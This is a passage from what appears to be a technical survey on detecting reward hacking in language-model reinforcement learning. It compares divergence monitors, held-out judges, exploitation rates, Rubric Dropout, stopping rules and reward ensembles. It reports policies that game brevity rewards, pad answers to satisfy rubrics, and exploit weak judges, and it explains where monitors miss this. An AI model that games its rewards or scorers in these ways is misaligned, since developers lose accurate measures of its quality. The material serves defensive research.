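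In real language models, the attribute scores moved apart within 500 steps. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard math problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. In the table, pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four answers is correct. The last column shows results with their proposed fix, described below.

| Qwen3-4B, math with a brevity reward | Before training | Correctness only | Sum of both | Gated reward |
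|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 0.049 | 0.503 | 0.207 | 0.438 |
| Share of answers under 200 tokens | 0.011 | 0.199 | 1.000 | 0.705 |
| Average length in tokens | 497 | 310 | 9 | 175 |

The policy trained on the sum of the scores ended up writing a bare answer template with a guessed number. It did hardly better with four attempts than with one, which suggests that it nearly always guessed the same number. It still beat the untrained model, probably because that model's answers often ran into the 512-token limit. The harm to performance shows up only in comparison with training on correctness alone.

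Giving brevity a smaller weight is an unreliable fix under GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In a group with no correct answers, brief answers earn the brevity weight w and the others earn 0, so the division cancels w. Brevity then has as much influence at a weight of 0.1 as at a weight of 1, and this happens on the hard problems, where learning correctness matters most. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, pass@4 was 0.213. Standardizing each reward separately before adding them didn't help either (0.217).

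### A search agent with five reward components

Verma's run involved a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching. The reward was a weighted sum of five components, all computed by programs:

| Component | What the program measures | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Word overlap between the answer and the known answer (F1) | Adds 0 to 1 |
| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Adds |
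| Cost | Number of searches or turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similarity between search queries | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Malformed search commands | Subtracts |

The agent could score well on the last four without answering correctly. Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent at step 1,000, according to the handbook's figures. By then the training reward was about 0.50, grounding was about 88 percent and the agent was making roughly one search per question. Verma dates the split later, saying that accuracy and the behavioral scores rose together until about step 1,302, when accuracy began to fall and the behavioral scores kept rising. At step 1,302 the run broke down altogether, with outputs growing until the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416.

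This is weaker evidence than the math runs. It comes from one run, and the fall of 6.9 points is smaller than the gap between two evaluations that Verma reports for one later checkpoint, which averaged 30.8 and 23.1 percent with 500 questions per dataset each. The handbook also has no curve for the correctness component of the reward, so the documented split is between grounding in training and exact match on held-out questions, which isn't strictly a divergence between two attribute scores. In a later comparison, a run with an ungated sum performed worse than the gated version but did not break down, so the form of the reward may not fully explain the breakdown.

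### Changing the reward instead of raising an alarm

All three projects used what they had learned about the components to change the reward. Li and colleagues and Verma both make the auxiliary rewards depend on correctness. The method in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, called *Trust-Anchored Gating* (TAG), multiplies everything by one trusted reward, the *anchor*. For one auxiliary reward it is

anchor × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

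With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. In the two-reward model with correctness as the anchor, this scoring reverses the theorem's result, and the policy converges to the hard behavior whenever ρ is above zero. In the Qwen3-4B run, the same scoring recovered most of the lost accuracy, with answers 44 percent shorter than those from correctness-only training.

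To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the policy on each reward alone for 300 steps, then pick the reward that moves its copy the least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy toward outputs it would almost never have produced before. They ended up picking correctness in every setting they tried. They concede that a small shift doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants.

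Verma's gate is similar but gradual. The other four components, combined as A, count only in proportion to a function of the correctness score F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × A

The multiplier on A is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If nearly every answer is completely wrong, the multiplier is almost always 0 and the policy learns nothing from the other components.

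The method of Yuan and colleagues, *Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection* (AMRP), doesn't require anyone to decide which score matters most. It keeps a running mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each score over the training batches, along with Δ_i, the latest change in the running mean. From these it computes three factors, using softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth function that is always positive:

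- Shortfall: S_i = softplus(k_s × (average of all the means − μ_i)), which is large for a score that lags behind the others.
- Volatility: V_i = 1 + λ × σ_i / (μ_i + ε), which is large for a score that varies a lot relative to its mean. Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
- Recent progress: P_i = softplus(−k_p × Δ_i), which is large for a score that is falling or stuck.

The weight of score i is its share of the products, scaled so that the K weights average 1:

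w_i = K × S_i V_i P_i / Σ_j S_j V_j P_j

Suppose the running means are steady and equal to the values at step 40, which are 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 each for format and length. If all three are treated as pass-or-fail scores, the default settings (k_s = 5, λ = 1) give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.065 each. A wrong answer with full marks for format and length would then earn about 0.13 points instead of 2.

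The results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the test sets for each task and on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Task and type of score | Score | Before training | Equal weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (program checks) | Accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| | Format | 25.6 | 94.4 | 70.2 |
| | Length | 56.4 | 94.2 | 69.3 |
| Answers with citations (automatic evaluators) | Correctness | 37.1 | 38.4 | 43.7 |
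| | Citation quality | 48.4 | 63.7 | 74.6 |
| Open-ended answers (learned heads) | Helpfulness | 55.1 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| | Correctness | 55.3 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| | Coherence | 63.4 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

In math, training with equal weights made the model much less accurate, and AMRP avoided that. The size of the benefit depends on the algorithm. With PPO instead of GRPO, accuracy was 54.3 with equal weights and 57.8 with AMRP. The results come from single runs, so it is hard to say how much each of the three factors contributes. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy to between 56 and 57, but changing the settings of the full method moved it anywhere from 54.5 to 60.7.

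AMRP is the closest published method to a between-attribute divergence monitor, since its shortfall factor measures how far each score lags behind the rest. However, it uses that gap to steer training, which carries the risk described earlier for any signal that becomes part of the reward. If the lagging score is easy to exploit, the extra weight increases the reward for exploiting it. This risk is small when the score checks a math answer against a known solution, and larger when the score comes from a learned head. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP doesn't validate the rewards it balances.

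### Learned attribute heads that rose together

The last three rows of the table are the only results here from learned attribute heads. Yuan and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 prompts and took the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from ArmoRM. With equal weights, all three scores rose by between 17 and 24 points. AMRP added only about half a point to their average for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Yuan and colleagues say the gain was small because the three scores were highly correlated, which left little imbalance to correct, and because equal weights already gave strong results.

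A monitor that looks for scores moving in opposite directions would not have raised an alarm, and these results don't show whether that would have been correct. ArmoRM supplied both the training reward and the final evaluation (on new prompts), without an outside judge. The answers may have become much better, or the policy may have learned to produce what ArmoRM overrates. Scores from learned heads may also move apart less often than scores from program checks, in which case the math runs give little evidence of how often this alarm would be useful for learned heads.

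### Whether the divergence came first

In the math and coding runs, a program scored accuracy by comparing answers with known solutions or running tests. A fall in that score is itself the damage, and a developer can see it without computing a divergence statistic. Divergence gives advance warning only if the easier scores diverge from accuracy before accuracy drops.

The math run by Yuan and colleagues doesn't show that divergence gives early warning. They give exact values only for steps 35 and 40. The format and length scores averaged 0.59 at step 35, so a large part of their climb to 0.94 happened in the same five steps as the fall in accuracy. Measured from step 35, accuracy moves in the opposite direction from both other scores at step 40. This is a clear alarm, but by then accuracy has lost two-thirds of its value. Verma's figures are even coarser. An alarm at step 1,000 would have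 come about 300 steps before the breakdown but after the fall in accuracy, which happened between steps 500 and 1,000.

Li and colleagues offer the best hint that the auxiliary score can rise before correctness falls. They describe this order in their training curves for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, but don't say how many steps separate the two changes. In their two-reward model, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, moving 1 percent of the policy's probability from the hard behavior to the easy one raises the auxiliary score by 0.009 and lowers correctness by 0.008 at the same moment, so there is no advance warning. But if the easy behavior first replaces answers that would have failed anyway, the auxiliary score climbs while correctness rises slightly. Advance warning is therefore most plausible early in training on hard problems, when most answers are still wrong.

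A run with the much larger Qwen3-30B would have been the best test. The auxiliary reward in that run was a deliberately planted loophole that rewarded negative final answers. Accuracy matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed from about 0.71 to 0.044. If the share of negative answers rose before the collapse, a monitor could have detected the rise in time, but Li and colleagues don't report how that share changed during the run.

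Even if the alarm gave advance warning, it would need to distinguish hacking from healthy progress. The endpoints of the Qwen3-4B brevity runs show that this can be hard. Relative to the untrained model, summing the rewards raised brevity by 9.5 standard deviations and correctness by 0.7. The gated reward, which worked well, raised them by 6.7 and 1.8. No score fell in either run, so a count of opposite signs would be zero for both. The gap between the two scores would be large for both (8.8 and 4.9). The untrained model almost never wrote short answers, so any model that learns brevity looks extreme against that baseline.

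Divergence can still reveal a problem that accuracy alone does not show. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems so hard that it started at about 6 percent accuracy. With the summed reward, it ended at 17 percent, not far below the 20 percent from correctness-only training, but its answers had a median length of eight tokens. A developer watching only accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed how short the answers were.

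## Checking attribute scores against held-out judges

A program can't check medical advice or research plans against a known solution, so a developer needs an outside reference, usually a held-out judge, to tell whether a rising attribute score means better answers (the next section covers a proof that such a reference is needed). The published evidence for divergence from a held-out judge as a warning signal is considerably better than the evidence for divergence between attributes, although it comes from language models that apply rubrics and not from learned attribute heads.

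### Pairing a score with a judge

The held-out judge should grade the same answers as the training scorer, at the same checkpoints, using the same definition of the attribute. That definition is the criterion's text for a rubric, or the annotators' guidelines for a learned head. If the training scorer treats correctness as factual accuracy and the judge also deducts points for missing steps, their scores can diverge without any hacking. The judge should also come from a different model family. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* uses two outside judges, one of which meets that condition. Both see a reference answer but not the training rubric.

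Pass-or-fail criteria need no conversion, since each scorer produces a pass rate. For ratings on a shared scale, such as 0 to 4, the gap for attribute k at step t can be written as

G_k(t) = [ (m_k(t) − μ_k) − (h_k(t) − η_k) ] / σ_k

Here m_k, μ_k and σ_k are the same as in the standardized change, and h_k and η_k are the judge's averages for the current and reference answers. The gap starts at zero, so a constant bias in the judge cancels out. In the hypothetical help-desk run, correctness fell by 0.1 according to the training score and by 0.6 according to the judge. With HelpSteer2's standard deviation of 1.27, the gap is 0.39.

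Dividing each change by that scorer's own standard deviation can create a false gap. A judge with noisier ratings has a larger standard deviation, so the same real improvement looks smaller in units of that standard deviation.

Having both scorers rate the same answers also reduces sampling error. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the average difference over 400 answers has a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 if each scorer rated a separate set of 400.

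### One attribute at a time

The gap in the average score can be much smaller than the gap in one attribute. With five equally weighted attributes, a gap of 0.5 on one adds only 0.1 to the average gap, and a gap of −0.5 on another cancels it.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) provides the clearest example of separate gaps. The team trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the reference policy as the grader. Each research goal had its own ten rubric items. For each item, the grader also listed which of seven general guidelines the plan violated. The guidelines, which include being specific, justifying the approach, and being efficient in cost and effort, work like attributes because they are the same for every plan. A stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4, graded plans under the same scheme throughout training.

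The training grader's overall score kept rising, but the held-out judge's score began to diverge from it after about step 120. The specificity scores diverged after about step 140. The divergence was worse for cost and effort efficiency, which improved according to the training grader but declined according to the held-out judge. The researchers used these curves to choose the checkpoint at step 100.

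Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the trained model's plans with the reference policy's on 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70 percent of the time overall, but only 36.4 percent of the time on feasibility, which covered unnecessary steps and complexity. So the efficiency gap reflected a real defect, which was already present in a checkpoint from before the total scores diverged. This is encouraging for an early warning, but it comes from a single run, and the researchers don't say at which step the efficiency gap opened.

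Separate scores can also help when two held-out judges disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers from a rubric-trained policy with answers from the reference policy, without seeing a rubric. Where each judge had a stable preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the reference policy in 1.2 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3 percent, so an overall gap would be useless here. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded qualities separately, it passed at most 1 percent of the trained policy's answers on avoiding redundancy, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the reference policy's, even in pairs where it had preferred the trained policy. Both judges seem to have detected the padding but weighted it differently.

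### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of a training judge with held-out judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. The held-out panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the reference policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1 percent in both domains.

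Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts per domain. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

E(t) = Σ w × N × J / Σ w × N

The sums run over all criteria of all prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 for a newly credited criterion and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it and 0 otherwise. The following invented case has one prompt, about a child's fever:

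| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges accepting, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends feverish babies under three months to urgent care | 5 | Unmet | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Gives a safe interval between doses | 3 | Unmet | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Unmet | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Names two signs of dehydration | 2 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
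| Uses plain language | 1 | Unmet | Unmet | 3 of 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. The urgent-care criterion, which has a weight of 5, is the only one that all three panel judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 50 percent. Two judges also reject the temperature criterion, but the rule requires all three to reject it, which makes the measure conservative. The dehydration criterion doesn't count because the training judge had already credited it at step 100. Meanwhile, the reward rises from 0.15 to 0.92.

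With the weak training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The medical rate with the weak judge also rose by about 25 points for the larger policies, which had 14 and 32 billion parameters.

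The level of this rate is hard to interpret because it counts criteria that gain credit and ignores those that lose it. A judge that changes its verdicts at random will therefore produce new credits, some of them wrong, even if the policy has learned nothing. When real improvement slows, these random credits make up more of the total. A developer could estimate the effect by computing the same rate between two sets of answers from one checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't do this, but the contrast between the weak and strong judges makes random verdict changes an unlikely explanation for the whole rise.

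Among 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the training judge had accepted part of a requirement with several parts in 36 percent of cases, credited something the answer only implied in 35 percent, and accepted a related but different claim in 29 percent. These shares hardly changed during training. The policy got more credit from the kinds of mistakes the judge was already making, not from a new kind. A developer who waits for a new kind of answer may therefore miss the onset of reward hacking.

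On answers from older models, the panel's members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 against human experts' labels. Macro-F1 measures agreement, giving passes and failures equal weight. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So a judge can score only slightly worse on ordinary answers and still mislead training badly, presumably because training pushes the policy toward answers the judge gets wrong.

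### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The exploitation rate only detects mistakes in applying the rubric. To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the reference policy. The panel judged both, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the reference policy on 78.4 percent. The rubric-free judges also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7:

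| Quality | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for having something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9 percent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and they met more of the criteria for having something but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

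The rubric-free judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have influenced the overall result. On questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But the separate ratings for correctness and conciseness also fell there, so the instructions can't explain everything.

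*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the idea that changing the criteria can matter more than changing the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from a different model family than the training judge, scored a trained Qwen3-4B's medical answers on two sets of criteria. On the kind of rubric used in training, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, so a developer who had changed only the judge would have seen an improvement. On physicians' criteria for whether the answer was appropriate for the patient, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

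The two projects disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubric leaves out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, in which criteria can offset one another. Its own experiments suggest that both are partly right. Grouping the existing criteria so that several must hold together raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 34.9. Keeping the sum and adding one criterion, about answering what the person asked and staying in scope, raised it to 34.2. A version that combined the added criterion with rewritten groups reached 43.1, still well short of the reference policy. (The added criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so some of that gain is unsurprising.)

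A held-out judge used for monitoring should score some qualities that the reward omits. Comparing each attribute score with a judge's score for the same attribute can reveal a scorer's mistakes, but it can't check conciseness if the reward has no conciseness score.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how much the policy's answers would change if it could read the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then computes the average log-probability per token of each answer under the same policy, once without the rubric and once with it:

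Δ(t) = average of [ log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric ]

If an answer has a log-probability of −1.1 per token without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the difference is −0.3. A difference near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric.

In all four main runs, Δ closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The two peaked at the same step with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies and with the weak medical judge, while Δ peaked 75 steps earlier with the 32-billion-parameter policy. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not help locate the panel's peak.

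A plausible explanation is that a policy trained against a weak judge eventually learns habits that earn credit from that judge but don't come from the rubric's text. Answers written with the rubric in view then become less typical of the policy. Response length doesn't explain the pattern, since answers grew the most in the runs where Δ stalled.

A serious limitation of Δ is that it treats the rubric as the target, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric omits. In the strong-judge runs, Δ kept improving until the last checkpoint, yet the rubric-free judges preferred the reference policy. Δ also gives one number for the whole rubric, not one for each attribute. A developer could put only the correctness criteria in the instructions and compute Δ for those, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that. A peak is visible only after the curve has fallen for a while, so the reported distance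 between peaks is not the lead time of a live alarm.

### Rubric Dropout and the overclaim fraction

Yang and colleagues tracked the score–judge gap on benchmarks the policy never trained on. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same benchmark answers. The medical benchmark was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts, and the science benchmark was ResearchQA.

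With the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, both scores rose at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them, which the researchers call the *proxy–gold gap*, widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the held-out score fell almost 22 points from its peak by step 600.

They also recorded the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the held-out judge rejects. The reverse error is *underclaim*. For unweighted pass rates, the two are related to the gap by

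gap = overclaim − underclaim

A judge that is too generous on some criteria and too strict on others could have a small gap and still be wrong often. This hardly mattered in these runs, since nearly all the errors were overclaims.

To reduce the hacking, Yang and colleagues introduced Rubric Dropout, which removes a random part of each prompt's rubric at every step so that no criterion earns a reward every time. It scores all the answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, which keeps GRPO's comparison fair. The next table compares the ordinary run with one that dropped about half of the criteria.

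| Qwen3-8B at step 600 (percent of criteria) | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge accepts | 87.7 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Held-out judge accepts | 48.7 | 52.3 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| Overclaim | 41.5 | 37.9 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| Underclaim | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The training judge's pass rates are nearly the same across the runs, while the held-out judge's pass rates differ by 3.6 points in medicine and 7.4 in science. The differences also vary a lot by attribute. In medicine, dropout raised the held-out pass rate for context awareness from 31.3 to 44.0 percent but left communication almost unchanged (35.4 and 35.9 percent). An average over all the criteria would have hidden most of the gain in context awareness.

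A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability one-half removes the whole requirement one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes it half the time. At 8 billion parameters, Block Dropout added 0.8 points to the late held-out score in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5 percent, then averaged 50.4 percent between steps 400 and 600. The dropout run averaged 57.4 percent over the same steps, about ten points below the ordinary run's best checkpoint, though taking the best of many noisy scores slightly overstates that checkpoint's performance. Nearly all of these results come from one run per setting.

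### Stopping on downstream evaluations

Zhang and colleagues' EvalStop rule stops a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and doesn't use the training reward. They designed it for a shared computing platform, where ending a bad run frees its processors for other jobs. In their simulation, 60 percent of the reinforcement learning runs involved reward hacking, and the evaluation score in those runs peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through.

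Two simpler rules did much worse. Stopping every run at a fixed point caught all the hacking runs but also ended 64.5 percent of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38 percent of the hacking runs, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too.

EvalStop's results depend on how noisy the evaluations are and how often they are run. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the rule caught 89 percent of hacking runs and stopped 7 percent of healthy ones. At 0.12, those figures were 70 and 14 percent. Checking every 5 percent of the run saved 24 percent of the planned compute, while checking every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent, because observing two falls then takes most of the remaining run.

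Zhang and colleagues name real training curves as the main missing test. The HealthBench scores that Mahmoud and colleagues published allow a small one. Both of their medical runs improved steadily up to step 150, and then went as follows:

| Step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
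| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The rule would have stopped the weak-judge run at step 300 and kept the best checkpoint, from step 200. It would have let the strong-judge run continue, because the score fell at step 400 but then rose. The rule works less well with the panel's reward in place of HealthBench. It would have stopped the weak medical run only at step 450, and would never have stopped the weak science run, whose score went up and down after step 250. The panel's reward came from 300 prompts and the HealthBench score from 1,000, so extra noise may be part of the reason.

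This small replay has two runs with HealthBench scores, and neither has a known onset of reward hacking. CHERRL, a controlled environment described in a later section, addresses that problem by planting biases in the judge.

### Judge cost and shared mistakes

The cost a held-out judge adds to a run depends on how often the developer uses it. Suppose each step produces 512 answers, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and the held-out judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge. Over 20 steps, the training judge grades 10,240 answers. Having the held-out judge grade 300 answers every 20 steps costs as much as having the training judge grade another 6,000, which raises the total grading cost by 59 percent. If the check runs every 50 steps instead, the increase is 23 percent. Developers can also save money by grading all the criteria for an answer in one call, as Yang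 and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both did.

But infrequent checks can come too late. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical runs with a weighted sum, and the appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first check at step 50, then to 23.8 by step 300. More than 60 percent of the drop had therefore happened by the first check. A sensible schedule would include frequent checks early in training and fewer later.

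A judge from the training judge's own family understated the damage in that project, measuring a fall in appropriateness of 8.2 points, compared with 28.1 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two judges also disagreed more as training went on. The share of physicians' criteria that the related judge passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed was 27.5 percent for the reference policy and about 45 percent for the trained ones. The related judge got the direction right, but a rule with a fixed threshold could easily miss such a small fall.

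Choosing a judge from another model family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, because they shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families provided only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, though they were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a much narrower task than grading medical advice.

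The usual formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.24, a panel of three judges is worth about two independent ones. Even that estimate may be too high for reward hacking, because these studies used ordinary test items, whereas training steers the policy toward answers that the training judge overrates. If the held-out judges share some of that judge's weaknesses, their errors may become more correlated as the run goes on, and their unanimous approval would then be weaker evidence of a good answer at step 500 than at step 50.

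### Selecting checkpoints with the same judge

A held-out judge is no longer fully held out once the developer uses it to choose checkpoints, because the developer then keeps the checkpoints that the judge scores highest.

Suppose that ten candidate models differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's errors about them also have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of quality. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the best of the ten will score about 2.2 points above average, but only half of that lead will reflect true quality. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes the error due to the choice of prompts but not the error due to the judge's biases, so the developer also needs a different judge.

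*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) follows the weaker practice of scoring held-out prompts with the training judge. The researchers argue that the rising held-out score supports using it to choose checkpoints. The rise does show that the improvement isn't limited to the training prompts, but the model could have learned a trick that also fools the judge on new ones. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't compared their judge with people or with other judges. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) instead kept external benchmarks out of training, tuning, checkpoint selection and reward design, so those benchmarks could still provide an independent check at the end.

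Goel and colleagues used final judges that were only partly held out. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to guide development and choose step 100, and it was also one of the three models that graded the final plans. The human experts were a more independent check, and the researchers consulted them only once, after development had finished.

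## How the signal compares with disagreement in a reward ensemble

Instead of paying for a strong held-out judge, a developer can train several reward models on the same preferences and measure how much their scores for an answer differ. Researchers have studied these reward ensembles far more than divergence among attributes. Both signals measure spread among scores, so the arithmetic is much the same. However, if two ensemble members score an answer's helpfulness differently on a common scale, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a helpfulness score and a correctness score can differ while both are right.

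### Where the spread comes from

Suppose an answer's true quality is q. Ensemble member j gives it the score

r_j = q + b_j + e_j

where b_j is a constant that the member adds to every answer to this prompt, and e_j is its error on this particular answer. Subtracting the ensemble's average removes q, because q is the same for every member:

r_j − r̄ = (b_j − b̄) + (e_j − ē)

Once the constants are out of the way, all of the disagreement is error. An attribute score s_k has its own true value, a_k, and subtracting the average doesn't remove it:

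s_k − s̄ = (a_k − ā) + (e_k − ē)

Squaring and averaging over the attributes gives

variance of the scores = variance of the true values + variance of the errors + 2 × their covariance

A real trade-off between attributes raises the variance of the true values, so the scores diverge even if every head is accurate. If the covariance between the true values and the heads' errors is negative, the errors can hide a real divergence. For example, if correctness falls by 1 while the other attributes stay level, and the correctness head overrates the new answers by 1, the scores don't diverge.

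If three ensemble members that all score helpfulness give score changes of +0.9, −0.1 and +0.1, at most one of them is right. The same changes from separate heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence may all be right, or the rise in helpfulness may be pure error, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Training on comparisons leaves the constants b_j arbitrary, so two ensemble members can differ on every answer's score and still rank the answers identically. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that taking the lowest or the median score then makes no sense. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that practitioners often overlook this problem, which can inflate an ensemble's measured uncertainty.

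Much of the disagreement in a reward ensemble can come from constants that each member adds to all its scores for a prompt. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and scored the answers in RewardBench. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for one answer had an average variance of 4.22 on chat prompts and 4.71 on reasoning prompts. They also computed the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, where the constants cancel, and found 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning. If a member's errors on the two answers are independent and equally large, constants account for about 72 percent of the disagreement on chat prompts and 99 percent on reasoning prompts. A monitor can remove the constants by subtracting each member's average score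 for the reference policy's answers to the same prompt.

### Turning several scores into one reward

Most work on ensembles uses them to build a safer reward, and the rules for combining the scores all involve disagreement in some way. With k members, the common ones are:

- Mean: R = (1/k) × Σ_j r_j
- Worst-case optimization: R = min_j r_j
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization: R = r̄ − λ × (1/k) × Σ_j (r_j − r̄)²

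Suppose five members give one answer the scores 4.0, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 and 1.2, and all of them give a second answer 3.2. The first answer ranks higher by the mean, 3.4 to 3.2, but lower by the worst-case rule, 1.2 to 3.2. Its scores have a variance of 1.22, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted rule gives it 2.79, which is also below the second answer's 3.2. Both rules protect against a policy that has learned to get undeserved high scores from four of the five members, but they also reject a good answer if the fifth member's low score is wrong.

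Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

R = −β × log[ (1/k) × Σ_j exp(−r_j / β) ]

The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and approaches the lowest score as β nears zero. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula becomes the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). For the first answer above, β = 1 gives 2.58 by the full formula and 2.79 by the Gaussian version. The Gaussian version fails when β is small. For the same answer, a β below about 0.28 gives a score under 1.2, which is lower than any member's score.

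Hahami and colleagues also calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71 percent. This is a serious problem for a rule that penalizes individual answers, but less so for a monitor, which can average the variance over many answers. If the errors were independent across answers, averaging over 400 answers would reduce the relative error to about 4 percent.

### Disagreement during training

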